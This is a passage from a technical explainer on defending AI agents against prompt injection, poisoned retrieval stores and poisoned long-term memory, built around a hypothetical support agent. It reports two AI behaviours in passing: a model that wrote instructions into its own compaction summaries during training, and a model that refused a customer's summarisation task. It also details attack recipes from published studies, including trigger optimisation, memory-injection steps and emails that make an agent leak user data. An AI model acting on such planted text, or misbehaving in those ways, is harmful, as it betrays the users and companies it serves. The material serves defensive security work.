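$$w_i=\text{MAC}_K(s,i,o,x).$$

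At compaction, a trusted program copies the tagged messages word for word and signs the ordered list. Before Progent derives any permissions, the gate checks every tag, the order and the number of messages. If a check fails, the agent can't call any tools for that turn. The agent still reads the summary, but Progent reads only the user's messages. Fei and colleagues tried eight kinds of alteration in 608 trials, and none got a false message through or hid a real one.

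The gate added less than half a millisecond per request and did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed. In 40 attacked sessions, the agent completed 19 tasks with the gate and 18 without it, when the harness labelled the summary as tool output in both cases. It completed 27 without any compaction, so the drop came from the summary. A company can get the same protection without signatures by keeping the history on its own server, where neither the customer nor the agent can change it.

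A signature proves who wrote a message but not whether the message is true. If a customer falsely claims to be exempt from refund checks, the gate will still deliver the claim. The gate also can't help when the user tells the agent to pay whatever account a document lists.

Signatures on text don't cover saved model state, either. Lin and colleagues' earlier example, in which reused state led to different decisions, comes from R²ECAP, a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues. Lin and colleagues explain that saved values carry information from the context in which the model computed them, so the values for a passage depend on the text before it. If a developer removes a stranger's page but keeps the saved values for the text after it, some of the page's influence may remain.

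Ordinary prompt caches avoid this because they reuse values only when all the earlier text is identical. Systems that reuse state more freely are at risk, such as KVUse, a recommender that saves the state for a user profile and uses it with different openings. Lin and colleagues advise auditors of such systems to identify the inputs and the model that produced the state. They also point to experiments in which compressing saved values affected when a model refused requests, even though a standard measure of its language ability barely changed. After a suspected injection, the safest course is to delete the saved state and recompute it from clean text. This takes computing time but removes any trace of the injection from the saved values.

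### Defences that read text

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, usually with the company's above the user's and both above anything in a tool result. This training doesn't guarantee that models will follow the ranking, partly because style outweighs labels, as Ye and colleagues found. It also depends on the harness labeling sources correctly. The agent framework smolagents gives tool output the user's role by default. In Fei and colleagues' tests, a smolagents agent with Progent added completed the attacker's action in 11 of 16 banking sessions.

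A written rule against injections helps some models more than others. Dabirsiaghi tested the rule from Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, on flattened conversations. It reduced the share of forged approvals that became user instructions from 83% to 62% on OpenAI's model and from 53% to 46% on Anthropic's. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the poisoned conversation in 10 of 18 runs, which stopped the attack but would also stop the customer's task.

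Input filters try to catch an injection before the model reads it, but they give no guarantee because an attacker can keep rewording the text until it passes. Attackers can word the injection as if it were meant for a human reader, as in EchoLeak, or replace commands with plain data. Fei and colleagues note that such adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated detectors. When they tested DRIFT, a defence with a built-in filter, the injection got past the filter in 11 of 20 sessions but widened the agent's permissions in only one.

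The injections that are easiest to filter may also be the least dangerous. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a post by the consultancy Convective, summarises an OpenAI report on an unreleased model that very occasionally wrote instructions into its own compaction summaries during training. After compaction, the model ignored a summary that told it to disregard developer messages. But it obeyed one that a filter for obvious attacks would have missed. That summary limited the answer to 30 words and ruled out tools, and the model gave a short refusal on a medical research task.

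A filter can also check the summary after compaction. Dabirsiaghi's version compares each statement attributed to the user with what the user wrote and with the untrusted text. It caught 77% of forged approvals and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate statements. A stricter version that required an exact match caught nearly all the forgeries but relabelled 72–100% of legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase.

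### Defences that limit actions

Separating planning from untrusted data offers a stronger guarantee. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as names and amounts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the origin of every value. The company can then forbid refunds to any account number that came from a web page, and neither model can override this rule. FIDES also labels data and passes the labels on to derived text, as in the earlier rule for derived records.

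The guarantee holds only if the labels are right and the rules cover the action. Fei and colleagues gave CaMeL a summary containing the injection, and it completed the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking sessions. It never did so when they removed the injection. These systems also don't stop a false statement on a web page from ending up in an answer to a customer.

Rigid plans reduce task completion most when later steps depend on what the agent reads, such as when it follows a troubleshooting guide. Progent's results give an idea of how large the loss can be. When the permissions from the first request applied to the whole session, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 cases. With new permissions for each request, it completed the second task in 41 cases.

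Limits on the tools are the simplest control. The refund tool could pay only to the card that made the original purchase, up to a fixed amount. The model would then not supply an account number, so a forged record could at worst cause an undeserved refund to a real customer. Emails could go only to the address on the ticket. These limits hold regardless of what the model outputs. They should block few legitimate tasks because ordinary support work stays within them, and staff would handle the exceptions.

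These limits don't prevent harm from actions they allow. Dabirsiaghi notes that Codex's default sandbox has no network access and would have blocked the attacker's download. An agent in that sandbox could still write harmful code to a file that someone runs later. Operators can also set many coding agents to approve every action automatically, which removes the check before a tool runs.

For the support agent, I would rank the tool limits first.

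They work even when an attack has fooled the model. The next priority is keeping the conversation history on the company's own server, because this takes little work and completely prevents attackers from submitting an edited history.

### What remains after the session ends

An injection ends with the session only if the agent stores none of the text. Chu likewise counts a threat as crossing sessions only if it involves a write to memory.

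However, an agent can also write to files other than its notes. Some coding agents load a project instruction file as a user message at the start of each session, and Fei and colleagues point out that the agent itself may be able to edit that file. In one of Dabirsiaghi's sessions, pi saved its own version of the attacker's guide in the project folder. Because pi had paraphrased the guide, its copy didn't include the forged approval. A word-for-word copy would have put the approval back in the context window the next time the agent read the file.

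A user can also reopen a saved session that still contains the poisoned summary. The prompt cache also remains after the session ends. Providers keep entries for between about five minutes and 24 hours, and a timing attack can still detect the customer's text during that time.

Before staff treat an injection as finished, they need a log of everything the agent wrote or sent after reading the injected text. If the log includes a saved note, an edited file or a stored summary, deleting the conversation leaves a copy that a later session can read.

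## Keeping poisoned documents from steering a retrieval store

One poisoned passage among the 100,000 in the support company's retrieval store can change the answer for every customer who asks a similar question, until someone finds and deletes it.

### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

To change an answer, a passage has to meet two conditions. The search must return it for the question the attacker cares about, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for answering questions from a retrieval store.)

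The attack builds each passage from two parts, one per condition. For the generation condition, GPT-4 writes about 30 words that support the false answer. The attacker gives this text to a model as its only context, asks the question, and has GPT-4 rewrite the text if the model doesn't give the false answer. One or two tries were usually enough. For the retrieval condition, the attacker puts the question itself in front of the text, because a question is most similar to itself. This works without knowledge of the embedding model. An attacker who has that model's weights can also adjust the words to raise the similarity score, but this made little difference to the results.

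Zou and colleagues added five poisoned passages for each of 100 target questions to a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. With a store of 8.8 million web passages, it did so for 91%.

They also tried each part alone. The search nearly always returned passages that contained only the question, but these produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. The false text alone filled about half of the five places in the search results and produced the attacker's answer for 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the false text alone was similar enough to the question to succeed every time.

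Agents that search in several steps were harder to fool. The attack succeeded on 52–72% of questions, depending on the dataset. All the models in these tests are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

### Why rank matters more than the share of poison

A search with $k=5$ returns a passage if fewer than five others score higher. The size of the store doesn't appear in this condition.

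Suppose a customer asks whether a refund is possible after an upgrade, and the system retrieves the five highest-scoring passages. If the five best legitimate passages score between 0.80 and 0.88, five poisoned passages that score 0.93 will be the only ones the model reads, even though they make up 0.005% of the store. If the company adds a million passages about printers, the poisoned share falls by a factor of 11 but the answer stays the same. An attacker who adds 1,000 false passages about printers poisons about 1% of the store without affecting the refund answer.

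So the useful number is how many of the $k$ places an attacker can take. Raising $k$ helps only somewhat. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, at most 10% of them could be poisoned, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The model also had to read ten times as much text.

A single poisoned passage is often enough to steer an answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested PoisonedRAG passages against Llama-3-8B. With five poisoned passages per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 92 of 100 replies on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. In 91 of those 92 cases, at least one of the poisoned passages could produce the attacker's answer without the other four.

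Spot checks are unlikely to reveal the attack if they use questions the attacker did not target. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 such questions, the search returned a poisoned passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

### Hidden triggers and single passages

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, works on any question that contains a trigger phrase. The attacker searches for a trigger that moves a question's embedding into a region where only the poisoned entries lie. In the earlier two-number example, a refund question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The trigger might move it, and any other question with the trigger, close to (−0.8, −0.6). If the store has no honest passages there, the poisoned entries rank highest. Questions without the trigger get their normal results, so the store appears to work.

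The AgentPoison paper reports that its attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. In the support company's store, that would be fewer than 100 passages. But the attacker needs a way to write to the store, and someone has to include the trigger phrase in a question. A customer could type it into his own ticket to get a refund, but he would struggle to get other customers to type it.

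A later attack, CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses no trigger and only one poisoned passage per question. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither a trigger nor write access. The attacker publishes a README file containing code, and an agent that runs the code builds its own store of false "successful experiences". A few poisoned records then made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks. This attack depends on the agent running code from a stranger's document, which the support agent has no reason to do.

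Attacks succeed less often with a single passage, and the measured rate also depends on what counts as success. When Dahal and Xiong planted one passage per question on Natural Questions, the attacker's answer appeared in 64 of 100 replies. Some of those replies only mentioned the answer or rejected it. A second model, acting as judge, found that 42 replies endorsed it.

### False relations in graph-based stores

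Some stores hold a graph as well as passages. A model extracts entities and the relations between them from each document, such as "error 4012 → qualifies for → refund". The agent answers by following these relations.

An attacker without access to the graph can still poison it by writing a document from which the model will extract a false relation. Lin and colleagues describe *GraphRAG Under Fire* (Liang and colleagues, 2026) as an attack of this kind. If many questions depend on the same relation, one false relation can affect them all. A second attack, ShadowMerge, uses ordinary conversations to add relations that conflict with true ones. When the system merges duplicate entities, it attaches the false relation to the same entity as the true one, which makes a search more likely to return both.

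Deleting the attacker's document may leave relations drawn from it in the graph. Each relation therefore needs a link to every document that supports it, so that staff can remove relations that only the bad document supported.

### Tampering with the database

Poisoned documents enter the store through the import process, but an intruder with access to the database can bypass it. If an operator exposes the database to the public internet without a password, anyone can copy the documents and perhaps change them.

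An intruder can change a passage's embedding without changing its text. In the earlier example, a passage on printer drivers at (−0.6, 0.8) scored 0 for the refund question at (0.8, 0.6). If the intruder overwrites the passage's embedding with (0.8, 0.6), the passage scores 1 and ranks first. A reviewer who reads the text sees nothing wrong. The intruder could also hide the real refund policy by giving it the embedding of a passage about printers.

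Metadata is just as sensitive. Changing one field from "web import" to "company policy" gives a stranger's page the company's authority, and changing a permission field can show an internal document to customers.

The company can find altered embeddings by running each passage through the embedding model again and checking that the result matches the stored embedding, apart from tiny rounding differences. To protect the metadata as well, the import program can compute a message authentication code over the text, embedding and metadata together, with a key that it keeps outside the database. Neither check detects a deleted passage, so the company also needs a signed list of every passage that should be in the store.

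Narrow permissions prevent much of this. The support agent only needs to read the store, and only the import program needs to write to it. If the agent's account can also write, an injection in one session can change the store for everyone.

### Who may add documents

The easiest defence against poisoning is to let only a short list of people and sources add documents. An attacker needs to insert only a few passages, so a single open route is enough. Public sources that look trustworthy can also give attackers a way in. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

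The support company would import its own manuals and release notes automatically but hold outside pages for review. The agent can still fetch a web page during a session if a customer's problem requires it. The page then affects only that session, rather than every later customer with the same question, as long as the agent doesn't save it.

Each passage also needs a source label that its author can't set. An author can falsely write that a passage comes from the billing department, so the system has to base the label on the account that uploaded it. The answer log should record which passages the model read so that staff can trace a bad answer.

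Source labels don't detect poison on their own. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) report experiments in which the source label separated poisoned from honest passages perfectly. They don't count this as a detection result, because the label only worked as a result of how they had assigned the sources. In a real company, an attacker may use an employee's stolen account, and the poisoned document will then carry a trusted label.

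### Filters at import and at search

Filters can check a passage when the company imports it or when a search returns it. The import filters in these studies caught few poisoned passages. Removing exact duplicates had no effect on PoisonedRAG, because GPT-4 words each false text differently. DRS, a filter that looks for passages with unusual embeddings, missed 70–85% of PoisonedRAG passages across the four collections that Kumar and Sahaym used. On one collection, it also flagged 15% of the legitimate passages.

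Filters at search have the advantage of knowing the question. Many have reported excellent results, but Kumar and Sahaym show that some of them mostly detect the copied question at the start of a PoisonedRAG passage. One such filter, RAGuard, checks how predictable a passage's wording is and how similar the passage is to the question. It missed 19% of the poisoned passages in their tests. When they deleted the copied question and changed nothing else, it missed 76%, although the search still returned 93% of the passages. (These figures come from 40 questions per collection and from their own version of RAGuard.)

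An attacker can make the same deletion. A filter that looks for copied questions would also flag many of the support company's legitimate help pages, because they begin with a question that customers ask.

At least eight of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed used poisoned documents that contained a copy of the target question. Twelve of the 21 didn't report the filter's false-positive rate at its working setting, so readers can't tell how many legitimate passages it removes.

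Attackers can also evade a detector by using more poisoned passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that measures gaps between passages' search scores. On HotpotQA, with a threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one poisoned passage. It caught none of the 96 successful attacks that used five, probably because five similar passages leave no gap between their scores.

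Combining filters helps somewhat. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which combined defences did better than single ones but didn't remove the risk.

### Voting with isolated passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which splits the search results into separate groups and has the model answer from each group alone. A poisoned passage can then spoil only its own group's answer, and the system doesn't try to identify which passages are poisoned. It combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each one. The keyword version counts each keyword at most once per answer, keeps the frequent ones, and has the model write a final answer from them without seeing the passages.

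A plain majority vote shows the principle. The support agent retrieves 10 passages, puts each in its own group, and asks how long customers have to request a refund. The right answer is 14 days. An attacker has placed 3 poisoned passages in the top 10, which leaves 7 honest ones. Let $a$ be the number of honest passages that lead to the right answer, and $b$ the number that lead to the most common wrong one, such as an old policy of 30 days. The attacker's best choice is to add 3 votes to that wrong answer. The right answer is certain to win if

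$$a > b + 3.$$

| Honest votes for 14 days | Honest votes for 30 days | No answer | Attacker's best total | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 5, for 30 days | No, a tie |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | No |

"Certified" means the result holds whatever the attacker writes in the three passages, even if they know how the defence works. An uncertified answer may still be right, for example if the attacker doesn't know about the old policy and so splits the votes for wrong answers. The guarantee assumes at most three poisoned passages, and an attacker with five in the top 10 has half the votes.

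Larger groups let the model combine facts from several passages, but they weaken the vote. If the 10 passages form 5 pairs, 3 poisoned passages can spoil 3 pairs, which is a majority.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions correctly without an attack and could certify that it would still answer 38% correctly under attack. Xiang and colleagues focused on one poisoned passage out of ten, which is easier to withstand than three.

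The method requires one model call per group, and the keyword version adds a final call. It also reduces accuracy when the answer requires facts from more than one passage. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that RobustRAG lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions from 78% to 54%.

For the support agent, the main problem is the case in the last row of the table. Voting suits questions on which many independent sources agree, but a company may state its refund period on only one page, and then no vote can certify the answer. Copying the policy into ten passages would produce more votes, but an intruder who changed the original before it was copied would control all ten.

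### TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG and RevPRAG

TrustRAG tries to counter poisoned passages in two stages. The first splits the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and drops a cluster if its passages are suspiciously similar. It also compares the wording within a cluster to avoid dropping legitimate passages grouped with a single poisoned one. In the second stage, the model writes out relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

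Zhou and colleagues planted one PoisonedRAG passage per HotpotQA question and again used Mistral-Nemo-12B. The attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 54% with only the first stage, and 13% with both. Accuracy on clean questions stayed at 78%. So most of the protection against a single passage comes from the model's own knowledge. That knowledge includes who runs a famous company, but not the support company's refund period unless it was in the training data.

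The first stage works better against several similar passages. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code on sets of ten passages, five of them poisoned. Even without the copied question, it removed 98% of the poisoned passages, but it also removed 12% of the clean ones. On a collection of financial documents, their own version removed 67% of the clean passages. Company manuals are repetitive too, so the support company should measure this loss on its own documents before relying on the filter.

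An attacker can also exploit the filter to block answers. When the search returned only five passages, all five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and the first stage left the model no passages for 84 questions.

Dahal and Xiong compared adapted versions of TrustRAG and of RobustRAG's keyword method on the same search results. With one poisoned passage on Natural Questions, their judge marked 42 of 100 replies as endorsing the attacker's answer without a defence, 20 with RobustRAG and 7 with TrustRAG. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number from 42 to 55. On clean questions, the judge couldn't classify 139 of 200 TrustRAG answers as correct or incorrect, so that defence may have made the replies vaguer.

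SeCon-RAG also works before the model answers, by assembling a set of passages that don't conflict with each other. According to Kumar and Sahaym, its evaluation used poisoned passages that contained a copy of the question, and gave no false-positive rate. It therefore doesn't show how the method handles better-disguised passages, or how much legitimate text it discards. A defence that looks for conflicts also needs a legitimate passage that contradicts the poisoned one.

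*RevPRAG* (2024) uses the model's internal activations to classify an answer as poisoned or clean. The operator therefore needs access to those activations. The support company has it because it runs an open-weight model, but a customer of a closed commercial API usually doesn't. RevPRAG's evaluation used 1,500 target questions per dataset and did report false positives, but Kumar and Sahaym found no released code to show whether its poisoned documents contained the copied question. Since the detector examines the answer, the agent must wait for the result before it replies or calls a tool.

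TrustRAG has the best independent evidence of these three, but it's a poor fit for facts that only the company knows. None of the three addresses tampering with source labels or permissions, and Kumar and Sahaym exclude altered indexes from their tests.

### Plausible false statements

The hardest poisoned passage to stop is a single ordinary sentence in a source that the retrieval store imports. Suppose a stranger edits a community page that a company imports, changing it to say that customers on annual plans have had 60 days to request a refund since March. An injection filter won't catch the sentence because it contains no instruction, and clustering won't help because there is only one copy. The sentence also reads as an update, which seems to account for its conflict with the official page. CorruptRAG likewise presents its false answer as confirmed by the latest data.

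Kumar and Sahaym tested something close to this. They took genuine passages, changed only the fact that mattered, and matched the usual length. On Natural Questions, the filter they trained had missed 12% of the poisoned passages when only the copied question was removed, but it missed 95% of these edited ones. The search still returned 86% of the edited passages. On medical questions, the filter missed all of them. Other filters might do better, but a filter that judges style will find few signs of tampering in text whose style is genuine.

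The company could instead lower the scores of outside sources, for example by multiplying them by 0.8. The false community page would then drop from 0.90 to 0.72 and fall behind an official passage at 0.75. But a forum post with the only working fix for a new error would also drop from 0.90 to 0.72 and fall behind an outdated manual page at 0.75. If enough manual pages rank above the post, the fix never reaches the model. A false statement that someone slips into the official manual would also keep its full score.

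A better approach is to limit what the agent uses each source for. It could use outside pages to explain an error, but get refund periods and customers' entitlements only by querying the billing system directly. The forum fix then stays available, and the false refund period can't trigger a payment. The agent can still retrieve wrong technical advice, so any fix that deletes data or changes security settings should need confirmation from an official source or a member of staff.

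## How long-term memory gets poisoned across sessions

A poisoned memory is usually a record the agent itself wrote from text an attacker supplied, whereas a poisoned document comes from someone outside the agent. The agent later reads the poisoned memory as its own experience.

A claim can also gain authority by being stored in memory. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo* that agents typically load memory into the system prompt, which models learn to rank above tool results. A model may therefore disregard a sentence on a web page but follow the same sentence when it is loaded from memory. Training models to follow this ranking more closely could make the problem worse.

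For an attack to work, the agent must save the attacker's content, a later session must bring it back, and the model must act on it. Studies measure different parts of this chain. The write rate is the share of attempts that leave the attacker's content in storage. The conditional use rate is the share of those stored attempts that later change the agent's behaviour. Multiplying them gives the share of all attempts that work:

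$$\text{end-to-end rate}=\text{write rate}\times\text{conditional use rate}.$$

Suppose the support agent saves 90 of 100 false refund claims to memory and later pays out on 30 of them. The write rate is 90%, the conditional use rate is 33% (30 of 90) and the end-to-end rate is 30%. Some studies count only the sessions in which the agent retrieved the saved record. If the agent had retrieved 50 of the 90 records, such a study would report 60% (30 of 50) for the same attack.

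### Poisoning memory with ordinary queries

MINJA needs only a user account, on an agent whose users share one memory. The target agent saves each question with the reasoning it used to answer it, and retrieves similar records as examples for later questions. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a question that other users will ask and decides how the agent should get it wrong. On the support agent, questions about refunds for annual plans might get the rules for another plan.
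2. The attacker asks a similar question, with extra text that leads the agent to write out "bridging steps". These connect the question to the wrong answer.
3. The attacker repeats the question with less and less of the extra text. The agent keeps producing the bridging steps, partly because it retrieves its own earlier records.
4. The last record contains an ordinary question followed by wrong reasoning in the agent's own words. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and copies the reasoning.

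In the MINJA experiments, the reported write rates were above 95%, and the reported success rate on targeted questions was about 70%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, a January 2026 study of agents that work with health records, attributes these figures to idealised conditions. The attack was much less effective when the memory already held legitimate records, which compete with the poisoned ones for places in the search results.

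Many memory systems also rewrite what they save. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA against three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, using a personal, a medical and a financial agent. Each system was loaded with 2,000 harmless records. MINJA succeeded on only 1–26% of the test queries, because extraction dropped parts of its reasoning or split it into separate records. With LangMem and the financial agent, the write rate was 98%, but the attack worked 1% of the time.

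These results come from a paper that proposes a competing attack, so they may not show MINJA at its best. But they match the health-record study's finding that the original rates are too high for a realistic memory. MINJA was also easy to notice in some of these tests. It cut the personal agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 93% to 46% when the agent stored conversations word for word.

### Surviving extraction and rewriting

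Wang and colleagues designed an attack, MemPoison, for memory systems that rewrite what they store. Like AgentPoison, it relies on a trigger phrase, which the attacker plants together with a false statement. The attack can fail if, during extraction, the system drops the trigger as noise, rewords it, or saves it in a different record from the false statement.

MemPoison has a model write a sentence in which the trigger and the false statement depend on each other, so that the extractor keeps them together. It also makes the trigger resemble a name, because models tend to copy names exactly. An automated search then picks the trigger's tokens with the help of two penalties:

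$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conc}}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert e_i-\mu\rVert^2,\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}=\frac1{BN}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \delta-\lVert e_i-c_n\rVert).$$

Here $e_1,\dots,e_B$ are the embeddings of $B$ sample texts that contain the trigger, $\mu$ is their average, and $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the centres of $N$ clusters of ordinary text. The first penalty is small when texts with the trigger lie close together, so a query with the trigger lands near the poisoned record. The second is zero once these texts are at least $\delta$ from every centre, which keeps the record out of ordinary searches.

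The attack worked on 77–95% of queries that contained the trigger across the three memory systems and three agents. On Mem0, it never worked without the linking sentence, and success fell to 36–68% when the search no longer favoured name-like triggers. Adding harmless records gave little protection. With 7,000 in memory, a search with the trigger still ranked the single poisoned record first more than 95% of the time.

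This attack has the same weakness as AgentPoison, because the trigger has to appear in a later query. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a document that the victim asks the agent to summarise. The attacker would then have to get content to the agent a second time, and the reported success rates don't account for this step because every test query already contained the trigger.

If the support company keeps each customer's notes separate, a customer using either attack can plant false claims only in their own notes. They might still get refunds they aren't owed, but they can't change the answers other customers receive. However, an attacker can get around this separation by delivering a MemPoison record through a document.

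### Poisoning memory with one document

An attacker with no account can tamper with what an assistant remembers about a user through a document the user opens. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack sleeper memory poisoning. The document leads the assistant to save a false claim about the user, which stays unused until a related conversation.

The attack puts any chosen false fact into one reusable template. To find the template, one model proposed wordings, a second explained why they failed, and the first tried again. A separate step reworded each false fact so its embedding lay closer to those of questions the user might later ask.

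Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 pairs, each with a document and a false fact. They designed 500 to change conversations, for example by inventing a brand preference, and 200 to change actions, such as where the assistant uploads files. When the models saved memories themselves, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the conversation facts and 91.5% of the action facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. When a separate program chose what to save from the conversation, GPT-5.5's rates dropped to 75.0% and 46.5%.

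The 99.8% is the highest write rate in the study, and it depends on the attack and the agent's setup as well as the model. A simpler attack, which put the false fact in a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to store it 4.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false facts when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. A company therefore has to test its own agent, because a published rate for the same model may not apply.

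Once the false fact was stored, the memory system returned it for 90–98% of related questions, compared with 3–18% of unrelated ones. When the fact was in the context window, related questions led the model to behave as the attacker intended in 42–85% of conversations and 60–89% of agent tasks. The 60–89% figure, which the paper's abstract features, excludes attempts that failed at storage or retrieval.

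The attack succeeded end to end in 41.0–73.9% of conversations and 3.0–66.0% of agent tasks when the later question was related, and in at most 5% of cases when it was unrelated.

Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly by refusing to save the facts, but it acted on 60% of the action facts that reached its context window in related tasks. An intruder who wrote such a fact directly into the database would bypass that defense.

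Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false facts, and Kimi stored 22. The attacks therefore carry over to real products, but the researchers chose ones that had already worked in their experiments, so the counts don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

### Dormant instructions in an email

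Trojan Hippo plants an instruction that takes effect when the user raises a sensitive topic. The attacker sends one email, and the agent saves the instruction to memory when it reads the inbox. Weeks later, the user mentions their income while asking about tax, and the agent emails the user's message to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to know when the user will raise the topic or what words they will use.

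Piet and colleagues built a simulated email assistant with four kinds of memory. For each kind and each of five topics, an automated search improved the attack email over many attempts. They then tested the best email on new cases, with 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive message. The table gives the share of cases in which the attacker received the user's data:

| Model | List the agent keeps | Mem0 | Search over past conversations | Past conversations kept in the context window |
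|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5, with emails prepared for GPT-5-mini | 5% | 0% | 70% | 35% |

These are end-to-end success rates, but each is based on about 20 test cases, so one extra success adds about five percentage points. The attacker in these tests also knew the agent's system prompt, memory design and tools. Piet and colleagues argue that a real attacker could learn much of this by building a copy of a public product. The last row suggests how much the success rate falls when the attacker prepares for the wrong model.

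For the first kind of memory, the system prompt included an instruction to update the agent's list when the user asked it to remember something. Gemini still leaked the data in 85% of cases. Nothing outside the model enforced the instruction.

Waiting didn't consistently weaken the attack. The order of the harmless sessions mattered more. Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 sessions 20 times for the agent that kept past conversations in its context window. The attack succeeded every time in 14 of the orderings and did much worse in the other six. A company that tests only one ordering could therefore underestimate the risk.

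### False facts in ordinary messages

GhostWriter can work without any instruction. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

The researchers tested 16 such scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, on five memory systems and four models. To help later searches find the record, they grouped a public collection of emails by topic and reworded the attack until its embedding was close to those of the relevant group. They used a different embedding model from the agents', so an attacker wouldn't need to know which one the target uses.

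About 98% of the attacks got into storage. These agents automatically turned every incoming message into a memory, so this figure mainly shows that extraction rarely removed the false part. The stored record changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time, though this apparently counts only sessions in which a search returned it. Torres and colleagues give no end-to-end rate for undefended agents. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly 59%, but this assumes that every search returned the record, so the true rate is probably lower.

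A poisoned record can change an agent's later behaviour only if the agent retrieves it. Torres and colleagues also tried to plant a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo in the agents' memories. The agents stored it about as often as they stored the GhostWriter messages, but it changed later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases. It was not worded to resemble the user's future requests, so searches seldom returned it.

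### False records of past successes

An agent may copy a procedure because its memory lists it as having worked before. MemoryGraft exploits this by filling the memory with false records of success. Srivastava and He tested it on a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. Each record pairs a request with the steps that supposedly completed it. The poisoned records include an unsafe step, such as skipping a check or uploading files to an outside server, marked as validated.

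The agent searches its memory once by keywords and once by embedding, then combines the results:

$$\text{Retr}(q)=\text{Retr}^{\text{lex}}(q)\cup\text{Retr}^{\text{vec}}(q).$$

A poisoned record therefore needs to rank highly in only one of the two searches. If each search returns five records, the attacker has up to ten positions to target.

The code in the attacker's README file writes the records directly, so a check on what the model saves would miss them. An attacker can also supply a false report of success as plain text, without any code.

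An agent may not copy every unsafe step even when much of what it retrieves is poisoned. In the GhostWriter tests, ExpeL, the only memory system that stored past attempts instead of facts, had the lowest rates of changed behaviour, at 28–63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because the agent treated its memories as examples, which it could ignore more easily than facts.

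### Six attacks on two agents

The studies so far used different agents, models and definitions of success, so their rates can't be ranked against each other. MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, runs several kinds of attack under the same conditions. It has 3,240 cases in six classes, with 600 in each of the first five and 240 in the last:

- Explicit command: a page or email tells the agent to remember something.
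- Conditional command: the text tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as "yes".
- Repetition before compaction: a document makes the same claim several times in different words, so that the summary keeps it.
- Plausible fact: the text states a false policy or preference and contains no command.
- False precedent: the text describes an invented past task as a success.
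- Poisoned procedure: the agent completes a task that includes the attacker's step and saves the whole task as a procedure.

After each attack, a separate model checked whether the memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it did, the researchers opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the agent followed the stored instruction. Both agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. OpenClaw doesn't save procedures this way, so the last class applies only to Hermes.

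| Attack class | OpenClaw: write rate | OpenClaw: conditional use | OpenClaw: end to end | Hermes: write rate | Hermes: conditional use | Hermes: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
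| Plausible fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Poisoned procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
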